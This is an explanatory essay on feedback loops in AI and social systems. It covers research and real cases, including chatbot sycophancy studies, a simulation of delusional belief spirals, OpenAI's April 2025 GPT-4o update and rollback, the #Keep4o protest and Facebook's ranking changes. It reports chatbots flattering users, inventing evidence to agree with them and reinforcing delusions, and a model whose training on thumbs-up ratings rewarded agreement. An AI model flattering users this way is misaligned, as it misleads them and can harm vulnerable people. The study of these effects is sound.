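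Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined being in such a conflict and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight turns. Those who had the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. The written replies had larger effects, of 1.5 to 2 points on the first measure and 1 to 1.5 points on the second. Telling readers that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement. In the face experiment, by contrast, the label did matter.

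The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because participants often read neutral replies as approval. The 1-point gap is therefore between participants with a supportive chatbot and those with a critical one. Some of the gap may have come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite.

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the same source again. This creates a second, slower loop if a company trains its next model on such ratings, because the training will reward agreement. OpenAI found this with the GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how participants' preferences affected a later model.

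### Belief spirals in a perfectly rational user

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office work. Within weeks, he believed he was trapped in a false universe, although he had no history of mental illness. He later suspected the chatbot was flattering him, but carried on. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites this case and asks whether such a spiral requires faulty reasoning.

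Their simulated user is a perfect Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. She starts out undecided between a true and a false claim. In each round she states an opinion, and if she currently gives the false claim a probability of p, she states that one with probability p. The chatbot replies with one piece of evidence. An impartial reply supports the false claim 40% of the time, while a sycophantic one supports whatever she has just said, even if the chatbot has to invent the evidence. If a fraction π of the replies are sycophantic, then

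probability that a reply supports the false claim = π·p + 0.4·(1 − π).

The user assumes that every reply is impartial, so each one raises or lowers her odds by a factor of 1.5. She becomes 99% sure of the false claim once she has received 12 more replies for it than against it.

Her belief in the false claim tends to grow when the probability above exceeds one half, which happens when p is greater than 0.4 + 0.1/π. If half the replies are sycophantic, she tends to drift towards the false claim when her belief in it is above 60%, and towards the truth when it is below. Two misleading replies at the start take her from 50% to 69%, so chance early in the conversation can determine where she ends up, as it does in Pólya's urn.

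The table applies these rules to conversations of unlimited length. Chandra and colleagues stopped theirs after 100 rounds, which gives somewhat lower figures.

| Chatbot | Threshold for p | Users who ever become 99% sure of the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Always impartial | none | 0.8% |
| Half sycophantic, may invent evidence | 60% | 31% |
| Always sycophantic, but only with true facts | 71% | 15% |
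| Always sycophantic, may invent evidence | 50% | 50% |

The third chatbot never says anything false, but each round it chooses between two true facts and picks one that supports the user's opinion if it can. So although preventing chatbots from making things up reduces the spirals, it doesn't end them.

A warning to the user has a similar effect. In another version, she knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and uses its replies to estimate how often it is. Spirals become much rarer, but when 10 to 50% of replies are sycophantic, spirals are still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above that range, they decline because frequent flattery is easy to detect. For a user who has been warned, selected facts are more dangerous than invented claims, probably because the selection is harder to notice.

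The simulation shows that a spiral doesn't require irrationality, but it doesn't measure how often spirals happen in real life. A rate of 31% is far too high for real chatbot users, because the simulated user gets all her evidence from the chatbot and has no friends, newspapers or doctor to consult.

### How common are serious cases?

Nobody has a good estimate of how many people have developed psychosis or mania, or got worse, because of a chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI reported that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of either condition, which *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) converts to about 560,000 people out of 800 million. That figure includes everyone who showed these signs, whatever the cause.

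Collections of cases give more detail but can't show how common harm is, because they consist of people who reported it. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 such reports and classified 102 as involving delusions. The chatbot had validated the belief in 50 of those 102, so its agreement may not fully explain the delusions. About a third of all the respondents reported an earlier mental illness. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) covers about 391,000 messages from the chat logs of just 19 users, mostly with GPT-4o. The most common themes were pseudoscientific theories and the idea that the AI was sentient.

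A transcript in which a delusion grows while the chatbot keeps agreeing doesn't prove there was a feedback loop, because the user might have got worse anyway. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) notes that existing evidence doesn't rule this out. It also points out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't help, so a less agreeable chatbot might not have made a difference.

### Two models of whole populations

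Errors can also pass between people before they reach the next AI system. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model this with two quantities, the average error in people's beliefs, e, and the error in the AI's output, q:

e(t+1) = m·e(t) + b·q(t)

q(t+1) = (1 − γ)·e(t) + γ·q(t).

Here m is how strongly people pass errors on to each other, b is how strongly they absorb errors from the AI, and γ is the weight of old data in retraining. After many rounds, the ratio of e to q settles to a constant, and each round then multiplies both by the same factor. This factor is the *spectral radius*, the size of the largest eigenvalue of the table of coefficients. Like the gain in a loop with one quantity, it determines whether errors grow (above 1) or die out (below 1).

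The spectral radius exceeds 1, and errors grow, when m + b exceeds 1. This condition doesn't depend on γ, the weight of old data. With m = 0.84 and b = 0.24, which add up to 1.08, errors grow by 5.6% a round if γ = 0.5 and by 2.8% if γ = 0.9. Keeping more old data therefore slows the growth but can't stop it. A filter that removes more than a third of the AI's error before it reaches people brings b below 0.16 and m + b below 1, so errors die out.

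The result depends heavily on one assumption. Bos and Bosi define

m = (1 − δ)(1 − μ)α and b = (1 − δ)μ(1 − κ),

where δ is the share of error that people correct or forget, μ the share of their information that comes from AI, κ the share of AI error that the filter removes, and α the factor by which the social network magnifies errors. If α is 1 or less, m + b is always below 1. Growth therefore requires a network that magnifies errors even without AI.

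AI content enters these equations without the factor α, so replacing human communication with AI can stabilise the system. The values above come from δ = 0.2, μ = 0.3, α = 1.5 and no filter. Raising μ to 0.6 lowers m + b from 1.08 to 0.96. This seems at odds with Bos and Bosi's remark that heavier reliance on AI raises the potential for errors to spread through the whole system. Bos and Bosi don't estimate α from data. Their equations are an approximation for small errors, so they can't show where growth would end.

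Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, add the loss of human skill. Their model has three quantities: human skill H, the quality of the available data Q, and the capability of AI models M. Skilled people produce good data, good data improve the models, and AI-generated content lowers the quality of the data. People hand over a share u of their thinking to AI, and their skill changes at the rate

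a(1 − u) − b·u·H + r,

where a is the rate at which practice builds skill, b is here the rate at which reliance erodes it, and r stands for outside help such as education. Wu and colleagues report that beyond a critical value of u, the system switches from joint improvement to decline.

But their equations don't produce such a switch as long as u is fixed. For any u above zero there is one fixed point, and it is stable. With a = b = 1 and r = 0, skill settles at (1 − u)/u, so it falls steeply but smoothly, from 4 when people hand over 20% of their thinking to 1.5 at 40% and 0.25 at 80%. M is also missing from the equation for H, so better AI has no effect on human skill unless it leads people to hand over more of their thinking. Making u rise with M would close the loop and might produce a real threshold. Wu and colleagues call their model conceptual and don't fit it to data. One testable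 prediction is that people who rely more on AI will write less varied text.

### What only long studies could show

The experiments with people described here lasted a single session or a few hundred judgements. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer one by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than the reverse. Hopkins and colleagues call for independent studies that follow people for longer.

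Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to a more or a less agreeable chatbot for several months and regularly testing their judgement without it. That would give friends, work and ordinary experience time to correct a bias, which they can't do within one session. To measure the gain over several rounds, researchers would have to retrain each group's chatbot on that group's own conversations and ratings. Another group could keep its original chatbot, so that any extra change in the retrained groups would be due to the retraining. Researchers would also need to test everyone again some months after the chatbots were switched off, since Glickman and Sharot didn't measure whether the bias participants learnt outlasted their experiment.

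## Why can a small correction fade, overshoot or tip a system over?

Suppose a company finds that its recommender shows too many cooking videos and makes a small change to correct this. A deliberate change to one part of a loop is called an *intervention*, and it can be a single push or a lasting change of rule. In the simple loop with a gain of 0.95, the effect of a single push that lowers the share of cooking videos by 5 points slowly fades. A change of rule that takes 0.25 points off the constant c lowers the share by only 0.25 points in the first round, a twentieth of the push's initial effect, but the reduction eventually grows to 0.25/(1 − 0.95) = 5 points and lasts.

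This calculation assumes that nobody changes how they respond to the system and that the loop has only one fixed point. A company that keeps correcting also needs up-to-date figures. If any of these conditions fails, a small correction can have quite a different effect from the one its designer intended.

### Acting on old figures

Suppose cooking videos have made up 30% of home pages for some weeks and the company wants 20%. Without intervention, the share would stay where it is. Let x(t) be the excess over 20% in week t. Each week the company removes a fraction k of the excess, but its figures are d weeks old:

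x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

| Week | No delay, k = 0.5 | Two-week delay, k = 0.5 | Two-week delay, k = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 22% |
| 2 | 22.5% | 20% | 14% |
| 3 | 21.3% | 15% | 6% |
| 4 | 20.6% | 12.5% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 20.3% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 15% | 20.4% |
| 8 | 20.0% | 22.5% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 20.0% | 25.6% | 30.9% |

In the middle column, the share reaches the 20% target in week 2. But the company's latest figure is the 30% from week 0, so it removes another 5 points. In week 3 it sees the 25% from week 1 and removes 2.5 more, although the share is already down to 15%. In week 4 it finally sees the 20% from week 2 and makes no correction, but by then the share is 12.5%. These swings shrink over time, but with k = 0.8 they grow, and soon after week 10 the formula gives a share below zero.

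The exact condition comes from Levin and May (1976), *A note on difference-delay equations*. The loop settles only if k is above zero and below 2·cos(dπ/(2d + 1)).

| Delay d (rounds) | k must stay below | Length of one full swing at that limit | Largest k with no overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 rounds | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 18 rounds | 0.08 |
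| 10 | 0.15 | 42 rounds | 0.04 |

The last column assumes the loop starts from a steady excess, and its values come from the formula dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹. A company with figures four weeks old can therefore remove at most about 8% of the apparent excess each week without overshooting. The swings at the limit last 4d + 2 rounds, which follows from the proof in Matsunaga (1999), *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0*.

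Matsunaga also covers corrections to two quantities at once. If the correction points 30 degrees away from the direction of the error, the limit for a two-round delay falls from 0.62 to 0.42. *Stability Region for Logistic Difference Equations* (2015) gives the same limit as the original condition for a nonlinear model of population growth, as long as the population is near its fixed point.

The company could avoid the problem by subtracting the corrections it has made since the date of its figures. If each correction has exactly the expected effect, this restores the limit of 2 that applies without a delay.

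### The beer distribution game

People often fail to make this subtraction. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) studied the beer distribution game, a classroom exercise from MIT. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Every week, each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, and the beer takes at least three or four weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5, but only the retailer sees these purchases.

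In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, with 44 players, the teams' costs averaged ten times those of a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings. Customer demand rose once, by 4 cases. Factory orders rose from 4 to an average peak of 32, an increase seven times as large, and then collapsed. Orders and stocks swung with an average period of 21 weeks, though customer demand did not.

Sterman found that a short formula explained about 70% of the variation in a typical player's orders:

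order = expected demand + α·(target − stock − β·beer on order).

Here α is the fraction of the shortfall that a player orders each week, and β is the fraction of the beer already on order that the player takes into account. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two thirds of the beer on order. One factory player, with an α of 0.65 and a β of zero, raised orders from 4 to 50 when the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20. On another team, the factory player counted everything on order and reduced the swings that came up the chain. The best settings in Sterman's simulations were α = 1 and β = 1, so a player who counted everything on order could safely correct the whole shortfall at once.

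After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch customer demand. Most drew demand that soared and then crashed, and blamed the customers for their losses. This mistake leads people to look for better demand forecasts, even though their own ordering causes the swings.

*Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect* (Croson and Donohue, 2006) found that the swings persisted even when every player was told how customer demand was distributed. Fu and Gonzalez found that players did improve significantly over repeated games. Sterman doesn't believe that real managers forget their own orders, but he suggests that something similar happens in whole markets, such as commercial construction, because no firm knows how much its competitors have already started.

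Delay can also lead people to correct the wrong thing. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. The timing of the defence affected the score most. After a bad game, players often launched their attack later instead of changing their defence. The size of this effect is uncertain because there were so few players.

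Language models can beat people at the beer game and still be unreliable. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) compared them with more than 100 students. The best set-up cut costs by up to 80%, using shared data and limits on the agents' orders. But untrained agents sometimes placed extreme orders, and repeated runs with the same customer demand gave different results. These differences grew from the retailer to the factory and, at each position, from week to week. In *Do LLM-based AI agents missteer accumulation processes like humans?*, a pilot study of a simpler delayed process, ChatGPT agents also did better than people, but both did poorly compared with a simple rule.

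### People respond to the new rule

Even with up-to-date figures, a correction can fail because people adapt to it. Economists saw this in the 1970s, when central banks tried to control inflation through the money supply. Each bank targeted the measure of money that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of the relationships between money and income had broken down, and the targeted measures seemed to be the worst affected.

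At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, describes the remark as a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. Marilyn Strathern gave the better-known version in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

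Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that the original relationship can be real, not a fluke, and still depend on the institutions of the time. Flukes may have added to the central banks' trouble, though. Anyone who picks the steadiest of several relationships is partly picking the luckiest, so it will tend to look less steady afterwards even if nobody adapts. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accordingly treat the law as a name for several distinct failures that come from pushing a metric too far.

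Robert Lucas gave the theoretical argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). An economic model summarises the decisions of people who do the best they can in their circumstances, and their best decisions depend on the policy they expect. Lucas therefore concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models".

One of his examples concerns inflation and output. A baker who can charge more for bread can't tell at once whether people want more bread or all prices are rising. She bakes somewhat more in case it is the former. Across the economy, this gives

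output above normal = s·(inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose s is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. In a year with 4% inflation, output is 1% above normal. An economist who plots many such years will find a steady trade-off, and may advise the government to keep inflation at 4% permanently. But once people expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation is zero and the extra output disappears. The slope s can change as well. If policy makes the general price level more erratic, the baker can infer less about the demand for bread from a higher bread price, so she responds less to it.

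Lucas accepted that the models of his time made good short-term forecasts. Forecasters kept refitting them to recent data, so the models could track changes in people's behaviour without explaining them. Likewise, a recommender model retrained every day may predict tomorrow's clicks very well and still be no guide to what viewers and video makers will do under a new ranking rule.

In an invented example, a company hosts 1,000 videos. The 200 that are longer than ten minutes satisfy 60% of their viewers, while the other 800 satisfy 40%. The company trains its recommender to favour long videos. The makers of 400 short videos then pad them to ten minutes, which makes them no better. Long videos now satisfy an average of 47% of viewers, so two thirds of the 20-point advantage has vanished. If the padding lowers satisfaction with those 400 videos to 30%, long videos average 40% and the advantage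 is gone. The company measured the original relationship between length and satisfaction correctly, but favouring long videos gave makers a reason to pad short ones, which weakened that relationship.

AI agents can also change their behaviour in response to a policy. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (Joo, Cheon and Lee, 2026) tested language models in a version of the beer game with a port that might close for three days. In some runs, the agents received a warning six days ahead that gave a 50% chance of closure, and an update four days later. A standard ordering rule that added a small, proportionate buffer did slightly better with the warnings than without them. The language-model agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as such a buffer requires, and most stocked up even in positions that the port didn't supply directly. On average, the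 warnings raised costs for all four models, and the increase was statistically significant for two. Someone who had studied only how these agents order in normal weather would have expected accurate warnings to help.

### Tipping points

A *tipping point* is a threshold past which a small further change moves a system to a different stable state. A standard example is the equation

dx/dt = h + x − x³.

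Suppose x describes which of two messaging apps a community uses, from about −1 (almost everyone on the old one) to about 1 (almost everyone on the new one). The term x is positive feedback, since people join the app that others are using. The term −x³ stops the growth when nearly everyone has joined. The number h is an outside push, such as a discount on the new app. The equation is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to such a community.

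Without a push, the fixed points are −1, 0 and 1. The outer two are stable and the middle one is unstable, so a community below 0 drifts to −1 and one above 0 drifts to 1. A positive h raises the lower stable point and lowers the unstable one until they meet at x = −0.58, when h = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value, the lower stable state no longer exists.

The table shows two communities that start on the old app and receive almost the same discount.

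| Time | x with h = 0.38 | x with h = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 10 | −0.64 | −0.60 |
| 20 | −0.63 | −0.55 |
| 30 | −0.63 | −0.30 |
| 40 | −0.63 | 1.16 |

At h = 0.38, the community shifts modestly and stops, but at h = 0.39 it moves slowly past the point where the stable state used to be and then switches to the new app almost all at once.

Now the company ends the discount, and h returns to zero. The first community goes back to −1. The second settles at 1 and stays there, because it is now on the other side of the watershed. Bringing it back takes a push of more than 0.385 in the opposite direction. This failure to return when someone undoes the original change is called *hysteresis*. For any h between −0.385 and 0.385, both states are possible, so one has to know the history as well as today's discount to tell which app people use.

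The discount must also last long enough. The second community crosses x = 0 at about time 31. If the company withdraws the discount before then, everyone drifts back to the old app, even though the discount was large enough to tip them. The effect of a push above the threshold can therefore be reversed for a while, and in this example the community barely moves for most of that time.

One warning sign is that the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it nears the tipping point. Near −1 with no push, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate of 2 per unit of time. At h = 0.38 the rate is only 0.19, so recovery takes about ten times as long. In the simple loop's terms, the gain over one unit of time has risen from 0.14 to 0.83, and it reaches 1 at the tipping point. But slow recovery doesn't prove that a threshold is near, because a loop can have a gain near 1 without having a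 second stable state.

### Calming some swings amplifies others

A correction that reduces one kind of disturbance may make another kind worse. The company with two-week-old figures, for example, might also face outside events, such as holidays and passing fashions, that keep moving the share of cooking videos up and down. The table shows the factor by which the company's corrections multiply swings of different lengths. A factor below 1 means that the corrections make the swings smaller.

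| Length of one full swing | Factor with k = 0.3 | Factor with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 weeks | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 50 weeks | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 20 weeks | 1.3 | 0.88 |
| 10 weeks | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| 4 weeks | 0.86 | 0.78 |

Both values of k are below the limit of 0.62, so the loop is stable with either. The stronger correction reduces the slow swings more. But it makes ten-week swings five times as large as they would be with no correction, because the share is already falling by the time the company responds to a peak.

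The engineer Hendrik Wade Bode showed that trade-offs like this are unavoidable in a large class of systems. Let S(ω) be the factor for disturbances of frequency ω. *Bode's integral* says that

∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0,

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. The logarithm is negative where the feedback calms disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, and the two areas must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, since pushing the surface down in one place raises it elsewhere. If the system would run away without control, the right-hand side is π times the sum of its growth rates. Amplification then has to outweigh suppression.

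The theorem applies only if the system is linear, its rules don't change over time, and the controlled loop is stable. For the right-hand side to be zero, the system must also be stable without control, and its response to fast signals must fall off at least as quickly as 1/ω². For loops that run in rounds, like the company's, there is a similar result in which the average of ln S over all possible frequencies is zero.

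Amplification isn't always harmful. A designer can try to spread it thinly over a wide range of frequencies, or put it where disturbances are rare. A slow loop leaves less room for this. The company acts once a week, so no swing in its data can be shorter than two weeks, and all of the amplification has to fit into the remaining range. The integral covers only feedback, so it doesn't restrict changes the company makes in advance, such as adjusting its recommendations for holidays it knows are coming.

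Societies meet none of the strict conditions. People respond in nonlinear ways, the rules keep changing, and nobody has measured S(ω) for a country. A regulator who reacts strongly to yearly statistics might calm slow trends but worsen swings that last a few years. The integral is a reason to look for this effect, but it can't prove that the swings will occur or that every gain in stability brings an equal loss of stability elsewhere.

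AI agents that adjust themselves while controlling something face another trade-off. For these, Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, derive a condition of the form

natural rate of recovery > cost of learning + cost of delay + cost of switching.

Stability becomes harder to guarantee as the agent updates its parameters faster, spends longer on reasoning or calls to other software, and changes strategy more often. An agent that takes longer to reason must therefore switch strategies less often to keep the same guarantee. In a simulation with two strategies that were each stable alone, the condition for stability required an average of at least 1.3 seconds between switches, but the system became unstable only below about 1.2 seconds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Eslami and Yu note that its terms may be hard to estimate for a language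 model.

### What a short trial can miss

Stopping a correction that has gone wrong helps show why it went wrong. If delay caused the swings, they stop too, and in the cooking example the share stays at its latest value. Deliberately lengthening the delay is a second check, because the swings should get longer. If the correction was amplifying outside disturbances, stopping it shrinks the ten-week swings but brings back the slow ones it had calmed. Giving the system a single push also helps show the cause. Its effects die out in a stable loop, so swings that continue for months in such a loop need fresh disturbances to keep them going.

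If people have adapted, there may be no swings. Instead, the measure becomes a weaker guide to what it stands for, mainly among those who know about the rule and gain from meeting it. When the rule ends, people no longer gain from padding a video, and the old relationship may slowly return. After a tipping point, the system stays in its new state even when the correction ends, and it returns to that state after small disturbances. Relying on this last test can be harmful, because by then the change may be very hard to reverse.

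A short trial can miss all of these problems. With the two-week delay and k = 0.5, a trial that ended in week 2 would show the share falling from 30% to exactly 20%. Six weeks of data can't show that ten-week swings have grown, and measuring 50-week swings would take several years. Anyone who compared the two discounts at time 10, when the communities are at −0.64 and −0.60, might conclude that the difference between the discounts hardly matters.

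How much people adapt to a trial depends as much on its size as on its length. If the company favours long videos for only 1% of viewers, few makers will bother to pad theirs. People may also respond differently when they know that a change is temporary. In Lucas's example, when the government announces a temporary income tax surcharge, people immediately start to spend a larger share of their remaining income. A trial of that surcharge would show how people respond to a temporary tax, so using it to predict the effect of a permanent one would repeat the mistake Lucas described.

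Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same system. Late figures might cause only a passing overshoot in a loop with one fixed point, but in a loop with two stable states, the same overshoot could push the system across the boundary between them. The company would then be correcting towards a state that the system no longer returns to.

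## What happened when companies changed live systems?

The company that kept overcorrecting its cooking videos was invented. Real companies change live systems all the time but rarely publish the results. Four cases are better documented than most: OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025, Facebook's new ranking rule of 2018, the experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and a 2023 experiment on X, formerly Twitter. The first two changes went out to everyone. In the other two cases, researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different feeds, which gives much stronger evidence about cause and effect.

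### A reward for the thumbs-up

In spring 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated it in April to make its personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI shapes its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also changed the model's memory and incorporated fresher data.

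Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports the company's early assessment that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. As an invented example, suppose a flattering answer scores 5 points less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 2 points to the flattering answer's score. With any one change, the frank answer still scores 3 points higher, so testing the changes separately would not reveal a problem. With all three, the flattering answer scores 1 point higher, and training starts to favour it.

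The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions before release, but none of the offline tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred the winning version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI launched HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it felt off.

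The rollout finished on Friday 25 April, and users complained at once. One jokingly asked ChatGPT whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it answered that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about a day. This correction was fast for a system with 500 million weekly users, and the delay was too short for the kind of overshoot that comes from acting on old figures.

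It is less clear how much the rollback reduced sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was the March update, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. The company kept the March version because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though we can't tell from such a list which version, if any, caused the crises.

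The cause of the flattery isn't settled either. The newspaper reported that staff found training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, whereas OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes. Retraining the model with a different change left out each time would help separate their effects, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

The company conceded that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That seems the more general lesson, because users give a thumbs-up based on how an answer feels when they read it. Whether users return each day is a slower measure with a similar weakness, since both satisfied and dependent users come back. Laboratory experiments on agreeable chatbots have since confirmed that people rate flattering answers more highly.

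### Users who wanted the old model back

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising users in distress. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that the older models disappeared from consumer accounts with no transition period. Within hours, users began protesting under the hashtag #Keep4o. Altman soon promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and by 12 August they could select it again. Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reported his admission that OpenAI had "underestimated" how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people.

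*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 13% described practical dependence, such as work routines built around the model, and about 27% described attachment to it as a companion. Many posters objected mainly to losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show why some people protested but not how many users felt the same way.

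The protest affected later models. OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who had wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had revised personalities and let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm. Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that an internal memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

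This loop is longer than the one through thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI had trained a model partly on people's approval, some users became attached to it, and their objections shaped later models. Warmth isn't the same as flattery, though, and the record doesn't show whether the later models became more sycophantic as a result.

OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure was low partly because OpenAI had stopped making GPT-4o the default and had restored it only for paying users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026, and argues that a technically newer model isn't always an effective replacement for the people who used the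 old one.

Some of them were still campaigning in October 2026, by then asking OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so that people could keep using it without the company's support. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 describes the proposal in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). Developers can still use two versions of GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, but OpenAI plans to shut these down on 14 January 2027.

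People reacted very differently to the two withdrawals. The April update had been live for only a few days, and people were glad to see it go. The model OpenAI removed in August was just as easy to switch off, but its users had changed, and some had built their work or their evenings around it for more than a year.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's feed would favour posts from friends and family over posts from businesses and media. He said the aim was to encourage "meaningful social interactions" instead of passive scrolling. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable.

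To rank posts, the company had to turn this aim into a number. The Wall Street Journal described the scoring system in September 2021, based on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction for five, and a substantial comment for 30, with adjustments for how closely the people were connected. The feed favoured posts that Facebook's models predicted would earn many points.

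A points system like this doesn't distinguish between conversations and quarrels. Before any adjustments, a post with 100 likes and no comments earns 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and ten long, furious comments earns 320.

According to the documents, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were turning towards outrage and sensationalism because such posts now did better. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had caused its posts to go from 50% to 80% negative. This is an example of Goodhart's law in which the producers adapt. Comments had been a sign of meaningful contact until the ranking gave people a reason to provoke them. The documents also suggest that Facebook had a second motive for changing the ranking, since comments and other activity on the site had been falling during 2017.

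Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform existed. One of its executives said that people will exploit any optimisation, which is why the company had a team to deal with the side effects. Nick Clegg, then its head of global affairs, accused the newspaper of mischaracterising the company's work and motives. By the time of the report, Facebook had also announced that it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts.

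Facebook's point about long-standing divisions is fair, but its researchers made a narrower claim about what publishers and parties posted. A ranking rule could make those posts angrier without having caused the country's divisions. The researchers' evidence is limited, though, because the Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own behaviour and Facebook published no comparison with a country or period in which the old ranking continued. The documents were also selected by someone who wanted to expose a problem.

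One later correction seems to have worked. In 2020, Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. The Washington Post, again drawing on the internal documents, reported that the company's data scientists then found less misinformation and disturbing content in people's feeds, with no drop in users' activity. The damage from a badly chosen weight was therefore at least partly reversible, even after two years.

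### Three months of different feeds in 2020

Haugen suggested that Facebook could improve its feed by showing posts in chronological order. Researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had already worked with academics to test this idea on volunteers during the 2020 US election. They published the results in 2023, along with those of two other Facebook trials. The academics had the final say over the analysis, and Meta could not block publication.

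*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports a trial of chronological feeds. CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* summarises another, in which researchers removed most reshared posts. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports a third, in which researchers reduced how much people saw from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning. Each trial lasted about three months.

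| Change to the feed | Participants | Effects on what people saw and did | Effects on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,400 on Facebook and 21,400 on Instagram | Much less time on the platforms; more political and untrustworthy content; less uncivil content on Facebook | None detected |
| Most reshared posts removed | About 23,400 on Facebook | Much less political news; fewer clicks and reactions; less knowledge of the news | None detected |
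| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources supplied 36.2% of posts seen, against 53.7% in the control group | None detected on eight measures |

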